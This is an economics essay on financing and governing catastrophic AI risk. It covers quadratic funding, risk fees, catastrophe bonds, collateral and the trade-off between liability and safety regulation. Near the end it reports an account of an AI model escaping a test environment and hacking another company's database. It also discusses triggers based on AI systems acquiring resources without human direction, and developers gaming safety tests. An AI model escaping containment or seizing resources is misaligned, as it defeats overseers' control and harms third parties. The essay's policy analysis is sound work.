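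*F* = (Σ√*c*<sub>i</sub>)²

Suppose two firms contribute $4m and $9m. Measured in millions, the square roots of their contributions are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the project receives 5², or $25m, of which the government pays $12m. If one firm gives the whole $13m, the project receives $13m and the government adds nothing.

The rule makes each contributor act as if it cared about the benefit to the others. At these amounts, another dollar from the firm giving $4m adds $2.50 to the project's funds, and another dollar from the firm giving $9m adds $1.67. The first firm therefore stops contributing when the last dollar of research is worth 40 cents to it, and the second stops when it is worth 60 cents. The project is then the right size, because the last dollar of research is worth exactly what it costs to the two firms combined.

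The earlier research programme cost $2bn and was worth $1bn to each of five firms. If each firm contributes $80m, the government adds $1.6bn and the programme is fully funded. If one firm withholds its $80m, the government's share falls to $1.28bn, the total falls to $1.6bn, and the programme cannot go ahead. Each firm therefore has a strong reason to contribute if the others do.

Firms could abuse this subsidy. A firm could secretly split a $13m contribution among ten supposedly independent laboratories, and the project would receive $130m. Trout calls this fraud, and officials could probably detect it in an industry with a handful of large developers. Collusion would be harder to stop. Suppose two firms each want a project that benefits no one else. Each gives $9m to its own project and $4m to the other's. Each project then receives $25m, although each firm has spent only $13m.

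The cost to the government also grows quickly, since the matching money required rises quadratically (*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, 2022). Ten contributions of $1m need a subsidy of $90m, while twenty need $380m. Buterin and colleagues offer a version for limited budgets, in which the project receives a fraction α of the quadratic amount plus a fraction 1 − α of the plain contributions. If α is one half, the contributions of $4m and $9m yield $19m. A smaller α brings back more of the original free-riding.

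In Trout's scheme, the government needs all of the fees, on average, to pay for disasters. If it spends some of them on research, taxpayers must cover that amount when a disaster happens, unless the research reduces the risk by enough to pay for itself.

Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, because developers would back whichever ones lower their fees most cheaply. But the fees depend on what experts believe, so a project that produces reassuring test results could lower them as much as one that makes the models safer. Someone would still have to check what the research achieved.

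### Writing down the disaster first

Insurers with no past claims to guide them can model how a loss might happen. They learned to do this for terrorism only after the attacks of September 2001. Before then, as Trout recounts in his 2025 article, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, and they then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

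Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses and pay the initial claims, while the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. The government later recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial policies. Insurers can therefore price terrorism risk again, although underwriters admit they are very uncertain about their models.

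Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly "data call", in which it describes one imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would lose. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and cripple a large cloud provider with malware. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The entire terrorism programme costs only $4m to $7m a year to run.

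In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI, in which the government would require insurers to estimate the losses from imagined catastrophes. They expect underwriters to temper exaggerated fears as well as complacency. They also think detailed scenarios would show officials which precautions to take, even if the loss estimates were rough.

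Agreeing on the scenario, including which losses to count, would remove one source of confusion. Trout collected estimates of the cost of a catastrophic cyberattack on the United States, which range from about $24bn to $1,100bn. Much of the gap arises because some estimates count only insured losses, while others count damage to the whole economy over five years.

However, the terrorism data call collects estimates of how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. An insurer that knows only that a catastrophe would cost $1,000bn cannot work out whether to charge $0.5bn or $10bn. Terrorism insurers can also look up which buildings they cover near the crash site, whereas many insurers are now excluding AI losses and so would have less of their own money at risk in an AI scenario.

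To supply the missing probability, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The separation matters because someone who has just invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its probability. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding the results gives an expected yearly loss. This total covers only the disasters someone has imagined, so the teams would repeat the exercise to add new ones.

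The coronavirus pandemic shows the value of identifying a risk in advance. Life insurers had long included pandemics in their models and fared fairly well. Property insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses on business interruption policies.

In one case, insurers also seem to have estimated a risk more accurately than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from nuclear premiums and found that insurers were assuming one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The official estimate, from 1975, was one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 may already have affected their premiums, and insurers often charge extra for uncertainty, so the comparison makes their estimate look better than it was. Serious estimates of the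 same risk can also differ widely, in this case by a factor of 50. Investors who buy catastrophe bonds provide another estimate, backed by their own money.

### When experts differ a hundredfold

Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the yearly risk under basic care at 0.1% and the other ten put it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, which gives a fee of $1bn, while the mean is 1.09%, which gives $10.9bn. If an official thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct basis for the fee, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. But a few exaggerated answers can change the mean a lot. The median is harder to manipulate, but it ignores a worried minority.

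The official can't know which estimate is right, but can ask which mistake would do more damage. The table shows the firm's total yearly cost if the fee depends on its level of care and the government misjudges the risk by the same factor at every level.

| Government's estimate | Basic care | Moderate care | High care | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true risk | $1bn | $2.4bn | $5.05bn | Basic |
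| The true risk | $10bn | $6bn | $5.5bn | High |
| Ten times the true risk | $100bn | $42bn | $10bn | High |

If the estimate is ten times too high, firms still take high care, but systems that earn between $5.5bn and $10bn a year are shut down, and society loses at most $4.5bn a year on each. If the estimate is ten times too low, every system that earns more than $1bn a year runs with basic care, and society loses at least $4.5bn a year on each. An official who must guess should therefore guess high, especially if most of the systems are very profitable.

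This reasoning assumes that the experts disagree about the overall danger but agree on how much each precaution reduces it. Suppose half of them think high care is no safer than moderate care. The average estimate for high care is then 0.225%, and going from moderate to high care costs an extra $3bn but prevents only $1.75bn of expected harm. A fee set ten times too high would still push the firm to choose high care.

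## Collateral and catastrophe bonds

A firm that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay the damages it owes, because its owners have already taken the money out as dividends or because the disaster has left it insolvent. Collateral is money that the firm deposits with an independent custodian beforehand and gets back only if it meets agreed conditions. The firm cannot use bankruptcy to avoid losing the collateral, because the custodian already holds it. Minimum asset rules, by contrast, leave the money with the firm.

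### Losing a deposit before anyone is hurt

Collateral also lets the state choose when the firm pays. A developer can lose its deposit for breaking a safety rule even if no harm follows, as under Tan's plan for uncertified systems. This gives developers a reason not to risk even a disaster that would leave no court to award damages.

As in Tan's race model, forfeiture for a breach also requires much less money than a penalty for harm. In the running example, the firm with $200bn saves a net $3.1bn a year by taking basic care instead of high care. A deposit of $6.2bn cancels that saving if inspectors catch half of such breaches each year. If they catch only a tenth, the deposit must be $31bn, which the firm could still post. A penalty that applied only after a catastrophe would deter the firm only if it had more than $857bn at stake, because catastrophes are much rarer than detected breaches.

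A fine of $6.2bn would have the same effect on a firm that was sure to pay it. The deposit is more useful if the firm might go bankrupt before paying, spend years in court, or gain so much power from its system that nobody could collect the fine.

A deposit's usefulness depends on the rule it enforces and on how accurately inspectors apply that rule. If inspectors wrongly accuse one careful firm in 50 each year, and an accused firm forfeits its whole $6.2bn deposit, a careful firm expects to lose $124m a year. Firms would therefore need a right of appeal.

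### How a catastrophe bond works

A developer can also raise the collateral from investors. Insurers have done this since the 1990s with catastrophe bonds, which pass on part of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in AI Frontiers, describe how AI developers could do the same:

1. The developer sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells bonds to investors.
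2. The company holds the investors' money, known as the principal, in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors interest, much as it would pay an insurance premium.
4. If an event defined in the contract happens, the company releases some or all of the principal to pay for the harm, and the investors lose it.
5. If no such event happens before the bond expires, the investors get their principal back.

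The Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, notes in a 2024 report on cyber risk that the money raised by a catastrophe bond usually sits in a trust account, so investors are not directly exposed to the issuer's bankruptcy. Victims are also protected from that bankruptcy, up to the size of the bond. Most catastrophe bonds pay only once, so a full payout leaves nothing for a second disaster.

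The capital in an ordinary catastrophe bond belongs to investors, so the developer loses none of it when disaster strikes. The bond therefore gives the developer a reason to be careful only if the interest depends on the risk. Tan, however, treats catastrophe bonds and escrow accounts as two ways to make a developer post its own capital.

### What investors would charge

Suppose the AI firm issues a $10bn bond that covers some smaller disasters as well as the $1,000bn catastrophe. Under basic care, the chance of a payout is 2% a year, and a payout takes three-quarters of the principal on average. Investors therefore expect to lose 1.5% a year. They also want a risk margin, say 4.5%, because their estimate may be wrong and the bond may be hard to sell. If the safe assets earn 4%, the required yield is

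4% + (2% × 75%) + 4.5% = 10%

The safe assets supply the first 4%. The developer pays the other 6%, or $600m a year, which is called the spread. On average, $150m of that covers payouts, and investors keep the remaining $450m for bearing the risk.

Investors often compare bonds by dividing the spread by the expected loss, which gives a multiple of 4 here. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), from a trade news service, puts the average multiple for new bonds at 2.29 and the average spread at 6.63%. Multiples can be higher for man-made risks. A 2026 bond, the first to cover terrorism in the United States, had an expected loss of 2.16% and a spread of 6%, according to Artemis, for a multiple of about 2.8. The Geneva Association found that the first cyber bonds had an average multiple of more than 8, compared with about 4 for other risks that are hard to model, such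 as meteorite strikes. A multiple of 4 may therefore be too low for AI.

If high care made a payout 20 times less likely and the multiple stayed at 4, the spread would fall to 0.3%. The firm would save $570m a year, far less than the $5bn that high care costs.

A larger bond would give the firm more reason to take care. Since investors charge several times the expected loss, each dollar of cover rewards care more than a dollar of accurately priced insurance does. If they charged 4 times the expected loss, a bond of about $164bn that paid out only after the full catastrophe would lead the firm to choose high care. The same effect would take about $657bn of ordinary insurance. But this works only if the risk margin shrinks in proportion to the risk. Artemis reports that some bonds with expected losses below 1% were priced at more than 10 times the expected loss, which suggests that investors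 want a certain minimum return however unlikely the disaster.

### Two proposals for AI bonds

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026, Cambridge University Press) proposes a bond for the unpredictable failures of today's AI systems. Reti and Weil, who focus on larger disasters, would add a surcharge to the interest each developer pays, based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index" that combines independent assessments of the developer's safety.

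| | Papyshev and colleagues | Reti and Weil |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Failures such as exploiting loopholes in instructions | Disasters such as a cyberattack on a power grid |
| Who defines the payout event | Each developer | Left to experiment in the market |
| How safety affects the interest | Investors respond to auditors' ratings | A surcharge follows a common index |
| Evidence | A mathematical model without data | Arithmetic based on existing bonds |

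In Papyshev and colleagues' model, an investor has one unit of capital. She can take a safe return *r*, counting the capital itself, or buy a bond that returns *R* unless a payout event wipes it out. Her utility from ending with wealth *w* is 1 − *e*<sup>−*aw*</sup>, where a higher *a* means a stronger dislike of risk. If she puts the probability of a payout at *q*, the two investments are equally attractive when

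*R* = −(1/*a*) ln[(*e*<sup>−*ar*</sup> − *q*) / (1 − *q*)]

For example, if *a* is 3 and *r* is 1.04, she wants an extra 0.7 percentage points of return when *q* is 0.1%, and 8.2 points when *q* is 1%. If *q* is above about 4.4%, she will not buy the bond at any yield.

The paper proves that the bond's yield falls if investors expect the system to do more good on average. The yield also falls if they are more certain about the system's effects, provided the average effect they expect is better than the level that would trigger a payout. Investors would therefore charge more for a system they think is dangerous, and a developer could borrow more cheaply by improving its risk management or disclosing more. But the model does not include the developer's choice of how much care to take, so it does not show that developers would respond by making their systems safer.

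Letting developers define the payout event is a more serious problem. A narrower definition makes investors less likely to lose their money, so they should accept a lower yield. Papyshev and colleagues' own model implies this, although they expect investors to demand a higher yield if the definition is too narrow. A developer could therefore cut its interest bill by choosing an event that will almost never happen. Victims would want a broader definition but have no part in the sale, so a legislature or regulator would have to set the definition for them.

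Reti and Weil estimate how much money a bond could raise, though without a model or simulation. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add a risk margin of four to six times that, so developers would pay 10–14% of the bond's principal each year. That is five to seven times the expected loss, a lower multiple, by Artemis's measure, than that of the first cyber bonds. If five developers each paid $10m a year, they could support a bond of $350m to $500m. Reti and Weil think this could grow to $3bn–5bn within years, particularly if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

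Their surcharge at least rewards a developer directly for a better safety score. But even if a perfect score cancelled the whole $10m payment, the firm in the example would recover only one five-hundredth of the cost of high care.

### Choosing the trigger

The trigger is the event that releases the money. Bonds with an indemnity trigger pay for actual losses, and they accounted for 81% of the money that catastrophe bonds raised in the second quarter of 2026. For AI, Reti and Weil consider a trigger based on damages awarded in court. The payout would match the harm closely, but victims might wait years for it while investors' money stayed locked up.

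Actual losses can also cause disputes about what the bond covers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The Geneva Association reports that some investors in cyber bonds had not realised that the bonds might cover accidents as well as attacks. They also worry about disputes over whether a hostile government was behind an attack, since ordinary cyber policies exclude such attacks.

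A parametric trigger uses a measurement instead, such as a storm's air pressure. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, by the actuary Xuan You, describes how Jamaica's $150m bond worked in two hurricanes. Beryl did significant damage in 2024, but its air pressure did not meet the threshold, so Jamaica received nothing. After Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, Jamaica had the full $150m by December. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the possibility that a payout will not match the loss, as happened with Beryl.

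The closest parallel to a catastrophe bond for AI is a small bond that covers cloud computing failures. It reportedly pays only if an outage lasts 24 hours and reaches a certain severity. Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) describes an Amazon outage in October 2025 that lasted almost 15 hours, although services were completely unavailable for only about 2.5 hours. It reports an early estimate of insured losses between $38m and $581m. The bond later expired without paying, according to Insurance Business' *Parametrix issues largest Cumulus Re cat bond for cloud risks*, and investors bought a larger replacement. The sponsor had wanted cover only for longer failures, so the trigger seems to have worked as intended, but a business that lost money during those 15 hours would have got nothing from the bond.

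AI has no accepted measure for triggering bond payouts that is comparable to air pressure or hours of outage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says this is why AI catastrophe bonds do not yet exist. Triggers based on a provider's outage or its withdrawal of a faulty model may bear little relation to insurers' losses. Reti and Weil suggest a trigger based on an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold without human direction.

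The Medicare breach shows two difficulties with this kind of trigger. A trigger based on unauthorised entry to a government system would have released the money even though the breach did little direct harm, and it might have been months before anyone outside the developer knew about it. Weather services measure hurricanes independently of insurers and policyholders, but a developer may be the only one that knows what its system has done, so the bond contract would need to give outsiders access to the system's records.

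A third kind of trigger releases the money once AI losses across the industry exceed a set total. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but the interest a careful developer pays would partly reflect its rivals' risks. Reti and Weil would use the safety surcharge to offset this. They also suggest combining triggers, so that a specified technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who was liable. This protects the money early, but victims still have to wait for the court.

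### Gaming the index and betting on disaster

If interest depends on a safety index, a developer will look for the cheapest way to raise its score. Suppose the best score saves the firm with the $10bn bond $570m a year. If it can get that score by spending $50m on training its models to pass the known tests, it gains $520m without reducing the risk of catastrophe. To make this harder, assessors could keep some tests secret and change them often.

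Assessors who depend on developers for work may also be lenient. Papyshev and colleagues suggest that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, that auditors do no consulting for the firms they audit, and that others check a random sample of their reports. These rules would make auditors more independent, but they would not help if the tests themselves failed to measure catastrophic risk.

Natural catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes rarely affect their other investments. AI catastrophe bonds may be less attractive because an AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to fall. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by holding the bonds and betting against technology stocks.

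A bondholder who bets heavily enough on falling share prices would profit from a catastrophe. For example, if she would lose $100m on the bond but gain $150m from the fall in share prices, a disaster would leave her $50m better off. She is unlikely to cause one, but has little reason to press the developer to fix a flaw and might prefer to keep quiet about it. An investor who would break even also has less reason to examine the developer's safety. Regulators could require large bondholders to disclose such bets, or bar them from holding positions that would gain overall from a payout.

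### The cost and size of the market

Trout and colleagues point out that catastrophe bonds are expensive because they are fully collateralised, meaning that all the money a bond might pay out must be held as collateral. An insurer that covers many independent risks can hold much less than the total it has promised, because the claims are unlikely to arrive together.

The lowest spread on any catastrophe bond in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.95%. At that spread, a $1,000bn bond would cost the AI firm $19.5bn a year even under high care, compared with $0.5bn for accurately priced insurance. With the $5bn cost of care included, the firm would shut down any system that earned less than $24.5bn a year, although running it costs society only $5.5bn. A deposit forfeited for a breach also ties up the firm's money, but it can be much smaller than the bond. If the firm could earn 12% on its own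 projects and the custodian's safe assets earned 4%, a $6.2bn deposit would cost it about $0.5bn a year.

A $1,000bn bond would also be about 15 times the size of the entire catastrophe bond market. Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* page listed $67.6bn of outstanding bonds in late November 2026. Even the $164bn bond from the earlier calculation would be more than twice the size of that market. Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026) gives a record $136bn for all insurance-linked investments in 2025. Cyber bonds are a tiny part of this total. Reinsurance News reports that Beazley, which says it has the largest cyber bond programme, had $670m of these bonds after its fourth major sale.

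The market could grow, since pension funds and sovereign wealth funds typically put less than 2% of their money into such investments. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that a very large AI incident might prompt investors to start buying AI bonds. In that case, the bonds would come too late for the first catastrophe.

Reti and Weil argue that even a failed bond sale would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they cannot judge the risk. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much, since developers know far more than investors and someone must still assess the risk before a sale. They conclude that bonds cannot replace safety standards, underwriting and audits.

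## Liability combined with safety regulation

A safety regulation requires a firm to take certain precautions before any accident happens. It applies equally to a firm with $200bn and one with $1,000bn, because it does not depend on what the firm could pay afterwards. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, whereas a court applying strict liability does not. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares liability and regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue it, and what each system costs to run.

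### The four considerations applied to AI developers

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of a man cutting down a tree. He knows far more than any official about the chance that it will hit his neighbour's garage, so the law relies on liability to make him careful. By contrast, officials can easily learn how to pasteurise milk, so the law regulates dairies. AI developers are more like the man with the tree, because they employ most of the people who understand the newest models. Courts face the same shortage of expertise. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the leading laboratories and may still own shares in them, so victims could struggle to find expert witnesses.

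The strongest argument for regulation is that a firm's ability to pay damages is limited. A developer with $200bn takes only basic care under strict liability, and in Chen and Hua's model, regulation is also preferable for extreme risks that full liability cannot cover.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens liability in the same way as a lack of money. If victims sue successfully with probability *q*, the firm minimises

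*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*H*, *A*)

A developer with $1,000bn then takes high care only if *q* is above about 86%. Victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or costs each of them very little. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Insurance doesn't solve this problem because, as Trout points out, insurers mostly respond to the claims that tort law allows.

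Ramakrishnan would make it easier to sue. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who showed that a model did something clearly wrong, such as an act that would be a crime if a person did it, could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than safety regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. This saving matters when a regulator would have to monitor millions of gardeners, but much less when it would monitor only a handful of AI developers. In the running example, moving one firm from basic to moderate care saves society $4bn a year, which would pay for a very large inspectorate.

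### One standard for firms that differ

Shavell's model combines a regulator who knows too little with firms that expect to pay too little. Each firm knows how much harm *h* it could cause, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms. The regulator must therefore set one standard *s* for all of them. If there is no liability, the best standard minimises

*s* + *p*(*s*) · E(*h*)

where E(*h*) is the average harm. This is the right level of care for an average firm. Safer firms have to spend too much, and more dangerous firms may spend too little. Under liability alone, every firm spends too little, but more dangerous firms at least spend more than safer ones, until the harm exceeds their assets.

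In Shavell's numerical example, the harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the probability of an accident is *e*<sup>−*x*/10</sup>, where *x* is the amount a firm spends on care. The least dangerous firm should spend about $69 and the most dangerous about $92. Regulation alone would require every firm to spend $86.12. If each firm has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, liability leads the most dangerous firm to spend about $89, more than the regulator would require.

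Adding liability changes what the regulator should do. Lowering the standard saves safe firms money but normally lets dangerous firms relax. If liability already makes the dangerous firms careful, they won't relax, so the regulator can set the standard for the remaining firms alone:

−*p*′(*s*) · E(*h* for the firms that the standard binds) = 1

The best standard falls to $70 and affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If assets are $70,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 65%, liability is weaker and the best standard rises to $76. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%, liability is too weak to make any firm spend more than $86.12, so the regulator should require $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

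In these cases, combining liability with regulation saves less than ten cents a firm compared with using the better one alone, on total costs of about $95. The saving can be larger when firms must choose between widely spaced levels of care. Suppose three developers could each cause the $1,000bn catastrophe and have $1,000bn in assets. A fourth, with less capable systems and $200bn in assets, could cause only $500bn of harm. Moderate care is best for the fourth firm, because its yearly cost to society is $4bn under moderate care, compared with $5bn under basic care and $5.25bn under high care. The regulator cannot tell the fourth firm from the others.

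| Rules | Three dangerous firms | Fourth firm | Total cost to society per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | High care | Basic care | $21.5bn |
| Moderate-care regulation alone | Moderate care | Moderate care | $22bn |
| High-care regulation alone | High care | High care | $21.75bn |
| Moderate-care regulation and strict liability | High care | Moderate care | $20.5bn |

When firms also face liability, the regulator should lower the care it requires from high to moderate. Using both tools leads to a lower total cost than using either alone.

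The moderate-care rule forces firms with less than $333bn to take more care. Firms with $333bn to $857bn already take moderate care, and liability leads the dangerous firms with more than $857bn to take high care. Requiring moderate care would still be better than requiring high care if one or two of the three dangerous firms had only $200bn, but if all three did, the regulator should require high care. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argues that earlier models in favour of combining liability and regulation depended on persistent enforcement errors, and shows that differences in wealth among injurers can be enough to justify combining them.

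Shavell's assumption of a single standard suits thousands of small firms better than four AI developers, whom inspectors could study one by one. But the regulator would need less knowledge to set a low standard than a high one. At a dangerous firm, going from basic to moderate care costs $2bn and prevents $6bn of harm, so an official would be right to require it even after overestimating the benefit threefold. Going from moderate to high care costs $3bn and prevents $3.5bn of harm, so the extra care might not be worthwhile if the official had overestimated the benefit by about 17%.

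The state may also know something about the risk that firms don't, such as how close a terrorist group is to making a biological weapon. Shavell extends his model to cover this. If the regulator knows that every firm would cause $10,000 more harm than it expects, the best joint standard rises from $70 to $81. If the harm is $10,000 less than firms expect, they are already careful enough and there should be no standard. A rule requiring moderate care has the advantage of applying even to an AI developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe.

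Combining liability with safety regulation can also help when money cannot fully compensate the victims. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers accidents that cause death or serious injury, where potential victims can change how much risk they face. Negligence liability alone is inefficient in such cases, and adding regulation may be better.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

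Regulation can improve negligence liability even if every firm can pay and every victim sues. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, study a firm that does not know what level of care a court will require. Let *R*(*x*) be the probability that a court will find care of *x* inadequate. The firm minimises

*x* + *R*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)*H*

More care makes an accident less likely and makes the firm less likely to lose in court if one happens. When the firm has a fairly good idea of the court's standard, a little extra care greatly improves its chance of winning, so it takes more care than is worthwhile. When the standard is very uncertain, a little extra care barely changes that chance, and the firm may expect to win many cases despite taking too little care, so it takes less than the best level.

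Kolstad and colleagues suggest genetic engineering as an example of this second problem, and AI is probably similar. Suppose a developer that could pay the full $1,000bn thinks a court is 40% likely to accept basic care, 10% likely to require moderate care and 50% likely to require high care. Basic care would cost the developer $6bn a year on average, moderate care $4bn and high care $5bn, so it chooses moderate care.

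If a regulation requires moderate care, a court will no longer accept basic care. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the relative odds of the other possibilities stay the same, so the chance that the court will require high care rises from 50% to about 83%. Moderate care now costs $5.3bn, while high care still costs $5bn. The developer therefore chooses high care, which is more than the regulation requires. As in Shavell's model, the best regulatory standard is lower than the level of care that society wants.

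This result depends on how courts respond to the regulation. Suppose the judges who would have accepted basic care now accept moderate care. Then the chance that the court will require high care stays at 50%, and the developer stays at moderate care. If firms already take too much care because they fear losing in court, a regulation increases the excess.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, found a gap in the proof. The damages a firm expects to pay when it loses in court may differ from the average damages. The proof holds if courts award the harm expected beforehand and the chance of an accident does not depend on whatever makes the court's view uncertain.

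### Should compliance excuse a firm?

A firm that obeys every regulation may still cause a disaster. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts by default treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. The courts treat a breach as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that secretly breaks a rule therefore risks damages as well as a fine, which helps deter breaches that inspectors cannot easily detect.

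A full compliance defence would remove the advantage of combining liability with regulation in the four-firm example. The three rich developers could escape liability by spending $2bn on moderate care, so they would have no reason to spend $5bn on high care. Society's yearly cost would rise from $20.5bn to $22bn. Requiring high care from all four firms would cost less, at $21.75bn. A legislature that wants a compliance defence therefore needs to pair it with stricter regulation.

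Even a partial defence could lead a developer to take less care. If compliance reduced damages by 15%, a developer with $1,000bn would find moderate care slightly cheaper than high care. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that immunity could freeze safety practice at the level the regulation requires, while researchers still know little about how to make AI safe.

The case for a compliance defence is that courts make mistakes. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that unpredictable lawsuits can discourage activities that benefit society. They think compliance should rule out liability entirely in some cases and only reduce the penalty in others.

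For example, suppose a system is worth $6bn a year to its developer and $10bn a year to society, both before subtracting the costs of care and accidents. Under accurate strict liability, the developer takes high care and makes $0.5bn a year. If juries also blame the developer for disasters that other firms caused, and this costs it an average of $1bn a year, it shuts the system down. A defence for firms that take moderate care would keep the system running and leave society $4bn a year better off than a shutdown.

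The choice depends on whether mistaken judgments or weak regulations would do more damage. A full defence seems premature for frontier AI, because regulators are still learning which precautions work. Legislators could offer more limited protection. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a developer's efforts to investigate and document its risks could count as evidence that it was not negligent. This would give developers less reason to avoid producing evidence about their own dangers, without excusing their other conduct.

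### Weil and his critics

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in May 2024 that tort law should support regulation of frontier AI. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. They worried that causation is hard to prove, that huge damages are hard to collect, and that tort law develops slowly. A case can take years or decades, and most cases settle before a judge can set a precedent. Liability also has the least effect on developers that wrongly believe their models are safe. But they would keep liability as a stopgap until Congress acts, and afterwards as a reason for firms to do more than the regulations require.

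Weil replied in August 2024 that tort law should be central, with other tools filling the gaps. He argues that regulations can enforce safety practices experts already understand, but that strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new ones.

He can answer most of his critics' objections. Legislators could write the liability rules before the first case reaches court. They could also require more insurance for more dangerous models, so that overconfident developers would have to convince an insurer. For harms that no firm could pay for, he relies on punitive damages for near misses, which work only if near misses are common enough and courts can estimate the risk.

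Weil also accepts that liability has gaps. It may not reach foreign developers, and a laboratory may be unable to stop government hackers, however much liability it faces. He gives a hypothetical example in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that causes harm. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm. Weil suggests that some direct regulation of openly published models and some security rules for frontier models may be justified.

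The two sides are closer in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Weil's compulsory insurance would stop a developer from deploying a dangerous system without insurance, unless investors supplied enough capital to replace it. He calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation.

Ramakrishnan has moved further from Weil since then. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he argued for building on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature while highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article, he says such capabilities are now emerging. He cites OpenAI's report in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. He also describes an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database.

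Ramakrishnan now thinks there is an urgent need for regulation that applies before harm occurs, partly because liability can discourage a firm from looking for danger. He thinks the law should require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and empower officials or independent experts to check that they do. Legislators could also counter the disincentive to investigate by making directors personally liable if their firm causes a catastrophe without having hired outside investigators. Ramakrishnan thinks such measures deserve consideration but doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He would still keep tort law as a backstop, in case regulators lack expertise or come to serve the industry.

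Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about which kind of liability to use. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it gives firms that cannot pay for a disaster somewhat more reason to be careful than strict liability does. But regulation can already require such firms to take known precautions. For a firm that can pay, strict liability adds more to regulation than negligence does, because it also rewards precautions that no regulator or court has thought of.

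### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Both sides accept that developers know more than regulators, but they disagree about whether regulators can know enough to help. Weil expects some rules to be too strict and others too lax. That is a serious objection to regulations that try to specify the best level of care, but a much weaker one to a minimum standard that liability supplements. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that the possible harms of AI are too unpredictable for liability to make firms bear the risk. Unpredictability also makes safety rules harder to write, though a regulator can order a developer to search for dangers without knowing what the search will find.

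Whether liability or regulation can respond faster is also partly a factual question. Courts can immediately apply a general duty of care to a new kind of accident, while an agency may have to rewrite its rules. But Weil's scheme also needs a new statute for firms to know what they owe before the first case, so slow legislators would delay both approaches.

Whether victims can trace AI harms to a particular system will probably depend on the kind of disaster. Weil contrasts AI with climate change, where carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. He expects AI harms to be more concentrated and easier to trace. If an agent breaks into a power grid, investigators may find records of what it did. If terrorists build a weapon with advice from several models, investigators may not be able to tell which one made the difference. Regulators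 could make liability more effective by requiring developers to keep records of what their systems do.

Some disagreements about liability and regulation are partly about values, so more evidence would not fully settle them. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could suppress AI products whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly and still make developers pay for the harm. Economists can try to measure the benefits, but whether accident victims should bear losses so that other people can benefit is a question of fairness. How much harms such as election interference matter is also a value judgment. Tort law mostly doesn't compensate these harms, so people who consider them as important as physical damage have more reason to want regulation.

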